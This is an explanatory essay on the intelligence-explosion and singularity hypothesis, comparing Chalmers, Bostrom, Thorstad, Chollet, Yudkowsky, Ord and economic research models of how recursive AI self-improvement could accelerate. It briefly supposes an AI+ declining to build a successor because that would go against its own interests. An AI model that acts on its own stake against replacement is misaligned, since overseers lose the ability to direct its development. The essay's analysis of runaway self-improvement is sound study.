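Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it on a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution might produce intelligence on hardly any planets. Anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, so human existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy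 to produce. Chalmers then gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, a forecast that looks cautious given the METR trend.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. An opponent of this premise could say that human intelligence is at the top of what is possible, or that people can build minds as intelligent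 as their own but no more so. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop at such a point.

Human enhancement could also produce AI+. Chalmers counts a person with a computer implant as AI+ if the combination is intelligent enough, and such a person might find further enhancements. But he expects this to be at best a first stage, because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may limit what implants can add. Later stages would need either wholly new machines or people who had given up their biological core.

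The third premise rests on the "proportionality thesis", the claim that any gain in a designer's intelligence brings a matching gain in its skill at designing intelligent machines. This assumption keeps the gains in the table at 10 percent. It needs to hold for only one kind of system, and only until machines reach AI++. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, that takes 49 generations with gains of 10 percent each.

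The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers said that his definitions rule out such a series, because a machine counts as the next generation only if it beats its designer by at least a fixed margin. This is correct, but the difficulty remains, because if gains shrink, there comes a point when no machine can build a next generation in this sense.

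Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly with an example. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. He admits that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, and he regrets that none of the commentaries concentrated on the thesis.

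A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences produced a parody that shows why the thesis matters. In it, a superteacher teaches better than any existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspects that the argument fails because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not train pupils to teach 10 percent better, and because the brain's capacity sets a limit. Designing AI may differ from teaching in both respects, but Good's five steps don't include that claim.

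Chalmers also offers a fallback argument in case gains in intelligence shrink. He supposes that AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and that they run on the computers they design. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. This is singular growth, and speed would pass every finite level within four years if physics allowed it. Speed alone would bring the halving gains to their ceiling sooner without raising the ceiling. But Chalmers argues that a fast enough mind would come close to AI++ anyway, and imagines one that achieves in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. The thinking alone would have to run about 158 million times faster, since five years contain about that many seconds. The Manhattan Project also had to build reactors and enrichment plants, and faster thinking would not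 have made that possible in a second.

Defeaters are anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy or money, and others are motives. For example, governments might forbid the research, or an AI+ might decide that a more intelligent successor was against its interests. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely defeaters, but when he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not prevent AI+, for fear that another country would build it first. Because shortages of resources count as defeaters, a reader can accept Chalmers's argument and still expect a shortage to stop the intelligence explosion.

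Most current systems that try to improve themselves look more like the column of halving gains. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews loops in which language models revise their own answers, prompts or surrounding code. Most of these loops level off quickly, and without an outside check the models often make their answers worse. The paper cites von Neumann's idea of a critical size, below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which their growth in complexity can become explosive. It suggests that the equivalent threshold for AI is introspection, a system's ability to simulate its own workings and choose what to change.

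Chalmers had already answered a related objection from Igor Aleksander, who held that building a more-than-human mind requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that machine learning can take a quite different route from human intelligence, so designers need not understand themselves first. The loops in the review also differ from the case that matters most for an explosion, in which models help a company train their successor, so the fact that they level off is only weak evidence that this larger loop would too.

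### Bostrom's recalcitrance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced the generations with a continuous rate of improvement. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If optimization power is 100 a year and recalcitrance is 20, for example, the system gains 5 units of intelligence a year.

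Now suppose the system does its own design work, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, a system that is twice as intelligent gains twice as many units a year. This growth is exponential, but it may be quite slow. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the two effects cancel and the system gains the same number of units every year. Bostrom assumes recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. A system that is twice as intelligent then supplies twice the effort and needs half as much for each unit, so it improves four times as fast, which is singular growth.

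In Bostrom's example, a system's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and grows a thousandfold just before 18 months, when it reaches infinity. These figures follow if human designers, whose work alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, keep working, and the system's own effort equals theirs at the start. If *I* is the system's intelligence, set to 1 at the start, and *t* is time in months, the equation is d*I*/d*t* = (ln 2 ÷ 18) × *I* × (1 + *I*).

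The result depends on the assumption about recalcitrance, which Bostrom supports with Moore's law. If a roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, going from 1,000 units to 2,000 takes no more effort than going from 1 to 2, so each added unit takes less and less effort. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that more capacity in a chip is not the same as more intelligence.

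The eighteen-fold rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity grew about three-million-fold over the same period. Eighteen times the effort was therefore adding about three million times as much capacity a year, so the effort per unit of capacity had fallen by a factor of about 165,000. This fall is slower than 1/*I*, but it would still produce singular growth once the system supplied the effort. Recalcitrance rose only in the sense that each doubling took more work. Thorstad's case against the equation therefore depends on showing that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware capacity.

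Bostrom also describes specific ways recalcitrance might stay low. Programmers might simplify the first brain emulation to make it run faster, an AI might absorb the whole Library of Congress, or its owners might buy it more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are likely but sees no reason for them to continue for long, and points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom further suggests that only one software insight may be missing, or that progress will speed up once AI can apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions restate the hope of an intelligence explosion without giving evidence for it.

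### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad defines the "singularity hypothesis" more narrowly than most writers. In his definition, the general intelligence of artificial agents grows at an accelerating rate through self-improvement, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and there is a break in human history. He cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

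Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts the claims about growth in intelligence. He argues that claims this large need unusually strong evidence. He also argues that ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole self-improvement loop, that resources and physical laws set limits, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it.

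Thorstad first supports this last claim with the work of Thompson and colleagues on chess, weather forecasting and other fields, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. Supporters of an intelligence explosion may say that these are poor measures of intelligence, but Thorstad replies that they should then name a measure that does rise exponentially.

Thorstad then applies the idea of proportional growth to Moore's law. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. Anyone who accepts this has to explain what "intelligence" means here, and why more of it would bring proportionate skill at designing machines or the extraordinary powers people expect of a superintelligence. The alternative is to concede that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware,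 in which case, Thorstad concludes, exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in hardware.

Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing adds 10 points of intelligence. Going from 100 points to 200 takes ten such increases, or 10 billion times as much computing. Going from 200 to 400 takes another twenty, a further factor of 10<sup>20</sup>. If computing grows exponentially, each doubling of intelligence takes twice as long as the one before.

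But Thorstad's conclusion requires more than slower growth: each doubling of computing must add only a fixed amount of intelligence. If intelligence instead rises with the square root of computing, it grows more slowly than computing but still doubles every two years when computing doubles every year. The scaling laws he cites, which relate a neural network's errors to its size, data and training, are power laws, as the square root is. His argument also concerns hardware, whereas self-improving AI would work on software too.

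METR's time horizon has since provided the kind of measure he asked for, because the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled many times. It does not settle the dispute, because task length is not obviously a measure of intelligence. Spending on AI also rose enormously over the same years, so the trend cannot be used to tell how much progress a fixed amount of effort would have produced.

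Thorstad argues that Chalmers's example of Turing samples growth at a single moment, when computing was new and easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer. And if design ability matters, it is far from clear that Turing was only slightly ahead of an average person.

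Chalmers's earlier reply to McDermott partly answers the worry about diminishing returns. He expects more intelligent systems to find new methods, so no single method has to lead all the way from AI to AI++. These systems could also leap to a distant kind of design without improving the present one in small steps. This resembles Kurzweil's chain of S-curves and has the same weakness, since a cleverer search does not guarantee that a better method or design exists.

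Much of Thorstad's case depends on how much growth his definition requires. With gains of 10 percent a generation, machine intelligence doubles in 8 generations but needs 73 for a thousandfold increase. He says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A claim of less growth also needs less evidence, and physical limits matter less to it because nothing suggests that human intelligence is close to them. His complaint about the Turing example is weaker too, since evidence about a few generations may be enough to support a claim about only a few. Bottlenecks remain a problem even for the smaller claim, because a step that nobody can speed up delays the first round of improvement.

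A machine a few times better than any human researcher would not meet Thorstad's definition, but it would meet Vinge's and might transform human life. The objection applies fully to Kurzweil's million-fold increase, because an improvement of 10 percent per generation would take 145 generations to reach it.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Thorstad grants that there is such a thing as general intelligence, but François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, denied it in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet described a brain as one piece of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argued that human intelligence lies largely in civilization and that the environment now holds it back, so a better brain alone would achieve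 little. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected intelligence to keep rising with civilization and AI, but at a linear pace.

One of Chollet's arguments relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without patterns, while the real world is full of them. He compared three ways of predicting coin tosses. A program that always gives heads a 73 percent chance suits only a coin with that bias. A second program can learn the bias of any coin: after *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it puts the chance at about two thirds. A person can do better by noticing that a sequence repeats "heads, tails, tails",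 while the second program would learn only that a third of the tosses are heads. None of the three is best on every possible sequence, but each works in a wider range of real environments than the one before.

Chollet also doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long, and noted that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learned to fly aeroplanes. He argued that children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection for brains that could do without them, and we can infer little from this about what engineers could build. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that far surpassed human players in three days by playing Go against itself, without the record of human games its predecessor had started from.

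Go is a favourable case, because the rules determine who has won. No such rules determine whether a scientific theory is right, and testing one may take years of experiments. Chollet's point about the environment is therefore a valid warning about bottlenecks, though it does not prove an intelligence explosion impossible. His point about culture is weaker. Chris Nunn had made a similar objection to Chalmers, and Francis Heylighen had made one about the body. Chalmers replied that if intelligence depends on a body and a culture, AI developers can supply both. Language models already learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

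Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with, for example, technological artefacts. A program might raise its own intelligence by rewriting its software, but a laboratory's techne also includes instruments that somebody has to build.

Chalmers's argument needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and some connection between that ability and others that people care about. It doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. If good programming systems write better ones, programming ability will explode. Ability in medicine may not rise with it, and Chalmers accepts that such connections are uncertain, but it would be enough if the programming systems could build other systems that were good at medicine. For human enhancement to keep pace, skill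 at improving software would have to carry over into skill at changing human brains and bodies.

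## What kind of feedback gives runaway growth

Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how much progress speeds up as the machines get better. Bostrom described this with recalcitrance. Economists and AI researchers more often use a single equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>

Here *A* is the capability of AI on some scale, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* is an elasticity, meaning that a 1 percent rise in capability makes progress about *r* percent faster. If a system does all its own design work, *r* is 1 when recalcitrance is constant, 2 when it falls as 1/*I* (Bostrom's own assumption), and 0 when it doubles with each doubling of intelligence.

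### The growth equation

In the table, capability always starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10 percent a year, so *k* is 0.1.

| Year | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 | – |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 | – |
| 40 | 5 | 9 | 55 | – | – |
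| Reaches infinity | never | never | never | year 20 | year 10 |

The doubling times explain the last row. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years and growth is exponential. When *r* is 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and each later one takes 41 percent longer than the one before. When *r* is 2, the doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, for a total of 10 years. In general, each doubling takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the previous one. If *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and growth is singular.

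An exponent slightly above 1 is enough for capability to reach infinity at a finite date, though that date may be very distant. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that the date recedes as the exponent approaches 1 but disappears only when the exponent equals 1. With the table's starting rate and an *r* of 1.01, infinity is 1,000 years away. After a century, capability has grown about 37,600-fold, compared with 22,000-fold for the exponential. An exponential growing at 10.5 percent a year instead of 10 would produce about the same growth over that century.

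*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a model used in many recent papers and borrowed from the economics of research. Twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress because some of them duplicate each other's work, so the size of the workforce enters with an exponent λ of at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as knowledge grows, and a number β measures how quickly. Suppose AIs running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed for a given level of capability. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and the growth exponent *r* is 1 + λ − β. With a λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.5, for example, *r* is 1.3 and growth is singular. If β is 1, *r* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

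In this model the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence does not, so Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Until about 1970, world population followed curves that fit the equation with an exponent of 2, including von Foerster's. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) summarizes Michael Kremer's economic model, in which a larger population has more ideas, and better technology then feeds more people. In the model, population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own square.

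Some economists reject singular growth from the start because it would require infinite knowledge at a finite date, which is impossible. Sandberg quotes a paper that rules out every exponent except 1 for this reason. He objects that a model need not hold forever to be useful, and Ord agrees. A singular curve might describe AI well while capability rises a thousandfold, then stop fitting.

### Between exponential and singular growth

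When the growth equation has the form *A*<sup>*r*</sup>, all super-exponential growth is singular. Ord points out that other forms allow growth between exponential and singular. If capability grows at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*, for example, its percentage growth rate is proportional to log *A*, which is proportional to the number of doublings so far. The number of doublings therefore grows exponentially, which makes the growth in capability double-exponential.

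For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every ten years grows to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion after 50 years. Its first four doublings take 10, 5.8, 4.2 and 3.2 years. The doubling time approaches zero, but so slowly that the total time they take has no limit. The quantity therefore eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite on every date.

There is a general test for which kind of growth an equation produces. If capability rises at the speed *f*(*A*), each small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

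*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite and *f*(*A*) never falls to zero as *A* grows. If *f*(*A*) = *A*<sup>2</sup> and *A* starts at 1, the integral is 1. If *f*(*A*) is *A* or *A* × log *A*, the integral is infinite. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm, which gives *A* × (log *A*)<sup>2</sup>, is enough to make growth singular again. Multiplying *A* × log *A* by the logarithm of the logarithm instead gives triple-exponential growth, which still does not reach infinity in finite time.

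Kurzweil preferred the form with a single logarithm. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, he argued that doubling the number of users makes a network only slightly more valuable to each of them, so its total value is proportional to *n* × log *n*, where *n* is the number of users. He also thought that a finite world could not produce infinite knowledge. Ord finds the single-logarithm form plausible for AI research if each AI researcher benefits a little from the work of all the others.

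The equations in Kurzweil's earlier essay give double-exponential growth for a different reason. They add exponentially growing resources to the feedback between knowledge and computing power. Sandberg asks why these resources should grow at a steady rate, independently of knowledge, when more knowledge would presumably enlarge the economy that pays for them. Kurzweil also says that cheaper computing attracts more spending. If resources rose with any positive power of knowledge, however small, his equations would give singular growth. To avoid this, resources would have to rise as slowly as the logarithm of knowledge.

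Models also differ in how they combine inventions. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil makes computing power proportional to knowledge. He calls this conservative because independent inventions usually multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better algorithm that each double a computer's speed together make it four times as fast. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies speed like this and that computers produce the new knowledge. Computer speed then grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so *r* is 2, whereas Kurzweil's assumption gives an *r* of 1.

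Moravec soon decided he had been too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a growing store of it takes computing power. He weakened his assumption step by step and was surprised by how far he could go. Even if computing power rises only as the square of knowledge, *r* is 1.5 and growth is still singular. The difference between Kurzweil's exponential and Moravec's singularity comes from an assumption about how inventions combine to raise computing power, which neither of them derived from data.

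### Generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but real feedback loops go round in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder in jumps a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to travel back. These gaps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the growth well enough. In AI, a company has to spend months training a new model before that model can help with the next one, and a new chipmaking technology can take decades. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*.

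If AI improves in discrete generations rather than continuously, its capability stays finite on every date, as long as generations never get shorter than some minimum length. Suppose each generation adds the square of its capability to produce the next, starting from 1. The generations reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after one generation time, when the stepwise system has only doubled. The stepwise system can grow super-exponentially, but only finitely many generations fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount.

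Singular growth thus needs generation times that shrink towards zero, and they have to shrink fast enough. Let *T*<sub>*n*</sub> be the length of the *n*th generation and Δ*A*<sub>*n*</sub> the capability it adds. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> + ... has a finite sum.
- Δ*A*<sub>1</sub> + Δ*A*<sub>2</sub> + Δ*A*<sub>3</sub> + ... grows without limit.

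For growth to be singular, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time, and their gains must have an infinite sum. He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner covers infinitely many ever shorter distances. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the generations last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time is infinite, and growth is not singular however large each gain is. If each lasts 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years instead, the total is about 101 years, and growth is singular even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

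This last case also shows that the label "singular" may mean little in practice. After 13 and a half years, the system would have gone through about a million generations but gained only about 14 units. Nearly all its growth would come at the very end, in generations far shorter than any physical process allows.

Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time, which researchers quote more often. Suppose each generation takes exactly a year, and AI becomes 2 times better in the first, 4 times better in the second and 16 times better in the third. The doubling time falls from a year to six months and then to three months, and keeps falling towards zero. This growth is super-exponential, but the fixed generation time rules out a singularity. A shrinking doubling time alone therefore does not show that growth will reach infinity in a finite time.

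### Solomonoff's example and a minimum generation time

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the machine learning pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an early model in which the generation time does shrink. He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years while only people do the research. He argued that once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price should halve every two years, because twice as many researchers are working on it.

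He estimated that 10,000 machines with the computing power of a brain would cost $100 million in about 2025. If $10 million a year is then spent on more machines, his equations reach infinity about 11 years later. With ten times that spending, they reach it in less than five years, and with a tenth of it, in a little over 21. He added that when equations in science produce an infinity, they have usually stopped being valid. He instead forecast that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

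Even this more modest forecast requires the price of computing to fall extraordinarily fast. In his equations, it halves every 15 days when the community is 100 times its original size. He thought continued price cuts were the critical assumption, since past cuts had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor, and he said that past performance was the only basis for expecting more of them. In an afterthought, he suggested that a machine's parts would work together much better than separate scientists do, so a machine *n* times as large would do much more than *n* times as much science. This contradicts the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, and it would make growth even more explosive.

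Ord restates the model with simpler numbers, the same ones as in Chalmers's fallback argument. AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years.

However, designing, building and installing new computers takes some minimum time, so the last column of the table assumes that a doubling never takes less than three months.

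| Doublings | Computing speed | Years taken, no minimum | Years taken, minimum of three months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

The two columns agree for the first four doublings. After that, the minimum makes growth exponential instead of singular, with four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase, each year. On the date when the unlimited version reaches infinity, computers in the version with the minimum are 32 times as fast as at the start.

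A million-fold increase is still possible within eight years if each doubling takes at least three months, but it takes 21 years if each doubling takes at least a year. Neither case produces an infinity, and only the first transforms much within a decade, so the length of the shortest practical generation matters more to the singularity hypothesis than whether *r* is above 1. The minimum would probably be longer in the loop Yudkowsky described, where people with brain-computer interfaces design the next interfaces, because each generation would include surgery and testing.

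Growth settles into an exponential here because every generation brings the same percentage gain. If each one added a fixed amount instead, growth would end up linear. Ord finds the constant percentage quite plausible and sketches how an intelligence explosion might then unfold:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work, so generations get shorter and growth is super-exponential.
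3. Generations reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Many things could set the minimum length or the ceiling, including physical experiments and the limits of present hardware. In the example with a three-month minimum, only the first 4 of the 20 doublings happen while growth is still speeding up. Most of the increase comes from the fast exponential growth that follows, so a forecaster who asks only whether growth will be super-exponential could miss most of the change.

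Growth does not have to be super-exponential to be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, the world would face a decade of progress every year, but the shape of the curve would not change. Sandberg describes an even milder case, which he takes from Yudkowsky. If machine intelligence rises steadily from a very low level, people may hardly notice until it enters the narrow range between an average person and a genius, which it could cross quickly. The machine would then surpass everyone, as Vinge's definition requires, without any acceleration.

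### How the choice of measure changes the result

CITP used the steady rise of computer chess ratings over more than 30 years as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Ord objects to such arguments because the rating is a logarithm of playing strength, and playing strength rose exponentially. Whether growth is super-exponential can also depend on the choice of scale.

Whether growth is singular depends much less on the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Researchers who disagree about whether the quantity or its logarithm is the right measure of intelligence should still agree about whether there is a singularity. The chess ratings, for instance, show no sign of one on either scale.

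This agreement fails when one measure can become infinite while another has a maximum. For example, an AI system might get 90 percent of a set of tasks right and improve by one percentage point a month. It would make one mistake in every 10 tasks at the start, one in 20 after five months, and one in 100 after nine months. After ten months it would make none, so the average number of tasks between mistakes would be infinite. Relative to its starting value, this average follows the *r* = 2 column of the first table, with months in place of years. Growth on this measure is singular, even though the percentage of tasks the system gets right only rises steadily to 100.

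Physicists call an infinity that comes from the way they measure something a coordinate singularity. The edge of a black hole was a famous example. Ord warns that METR's time horizon is somewhat like the number of tasks between mistakes. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never fails at the kinds of task in METR's tests. That system might still lack creativity or learn from new experience much more slowly than a person, and other systems could be far better at harder problems.

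Ord has the same concern about computing power and efficiency. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. In fields without such answers, a system's performance might level off even with unlimited computation. An explosion in efficiency could then end with machines still worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work. They could be extremely useful for designing software but much less useful for medicine or brain research, where the important results come from patients.

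### Testing for singular growth with real data

If AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after that, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e<sup>0.05*t*²</sup>, where *t* is the number of months. A reader of the economic models might conclude that this growth is singular, because it is faster than exponential, but capability would still be finite on every date.

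More data would not remove the difficulty, because the integral that determines whether growth is singular runs over every level of capability up to infinity, and measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached. For example, *r* could be 1.5 until AI is a thousand times as capable as today, then fall to 0.9 as ideas become scarce. Growth would look singular for a long time and then turn out not to be. Growth could also be slow at first until a discovery pushes *r* above 1. When *r* is close to 1, small errors matter, since values of 0.99 and 1.01 give almost the same curve for decades.

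Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) are more optimistic about such tests in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, published nine months before Ord's paper. They want companies and regulators to use records of electric power, data, spending and test scores to find out whether runaway growth is possible. They add up the elasticities of the different channels, so two loops that are too weak on their own can be strong enough together. For example, if better AI speeds up progress with an elasticity of 0.8 through algorithms and 0.3 through the extra computing power it pays for, the total is 1.1.

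Their mathematics agrees with Ord's as long as improvement is continuous. They prove that growth is singular if, above some level of *A*, progress is always at least as fast as *k* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup> with *r* above 1. Their formula for the latest possible date of the singularity gives 20 and 10 years for the last two columns of the first table. They also prove that growth cannot be singular if Ord's integral is infinite, as it is for *A* × log *A*. In their model, a limit on electric power rules out a singularity only if the rate of progress with fixed resources grows at most slightly faster than in proportion to capability.

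The two results differ in how they treat generation time, the time between rounds of improvement. Jafari and colleagues start with separate rounds and let the time between them shrink to zero to get a continuous equation. They therefore assume what Ord's theorem makes a condition of singular growth. If generation time has any minimum, their proof that growth must reach infinity no longer applies, although a process that meets the proof's condition could still grow dangerously fast.

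Their proposed test is also weaker than their theorem. Under the test, a sustained elasticity above 1, before resources become a constraint, counts as evidence for singular growth. For *A* × log *A*, the elasticity is 1 + 1/ln *A*, or about 1.14 when capability has grown a thousandfold from 1 and 1.07 after a millionfold increase. It stays above 1 however long it is measured, but there is no singularity. The theorem excludes this case because it requires the elasticity to stay above 1 by a fixed margin at all higher levels of capability, which no test can check.

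Conversely, they would certify that growth is not singular if the data fail to show an elasticity above 1 and an upper bound on progress also rules out singular growth. Poor measurements would make this certificate easier to get, because noise can hide an elasticity above 1. The bound does not help much, because it too concerns levels of capability that nobody has observed.

Another problem is that capability can never become infinite on the scale they recommend, whatever the feedback, because the scale measures how far a system's errors have fallen towards the lowest error possible. If the error rate on a single task is 10 percent now and cannot go below 1 percent, capability can rise by at most 2.3 units, the natural logarithm of 10. They also claim that elasticities stay the same if someone rescales the error scores without changing their order. Taking logarithms preserves order, but it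 turns exponential growth, which has an elasticity of 1, into straight-line growth, which has an elasticity of 0.

Ord still treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times could shrink. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for a model's initial training and its later training on problems with checkable answers.

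## Whether research yields enough to keep the feedback going

When AI systems do AI research, better systems get more research done, but further improvements become harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty. No company has yet handed all its research to machines, so most of the evidence comes from human research. Economists have measured how fast progress there slows when research effort stays the same.

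### Jones's model of research

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier theories implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. But the number of scientists and engineers in rich countries had risen several-fold since 1950, and growth had not sped up. Jones's equation accounts for this with two drags on research:

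d*A*/d*t* = *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, and β for ideas becoming harder to find, as in Ord's model. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. If β is 0.5 and the workforce stays the same size, technology's growth rate falls by 29 percent each time technology doubles. With these values, the workforce has to grow by 54 percent with every doubling to keep the growth rate steady.

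Steady growth in technology therefore requires a growing research workforce. In the long run, technology grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. With these numbers the ratio is 1.6, so a workforce that grows by 2 percent a year keeps technology growing by about 3.2 percent a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Economists can estimate it from two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately. It also determines whether progress speeds up or slows down when the researchers are machines. Suppose each doubling of technology doubles the number of AI researchers. With a return of 1.6, keeping up the old pace takes only 1.54 times as many researchers, so progress speeds up. With a return of 0.5, it takes four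 times as many, so progress slows down. The threshold is a return of 1, which is equivalent to an exponent *r* of 1 in the growth equation.

### What Moore's law shows about the return to research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for these drags in particular products, industries and firms. They divided the growth rate of a measure such as crop yields or chip density by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so the count also reflects spending on equipment. Wherever they looked, research effort was rising and research productivity was falling sharply. The doubling of chip density described by Moore's law had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

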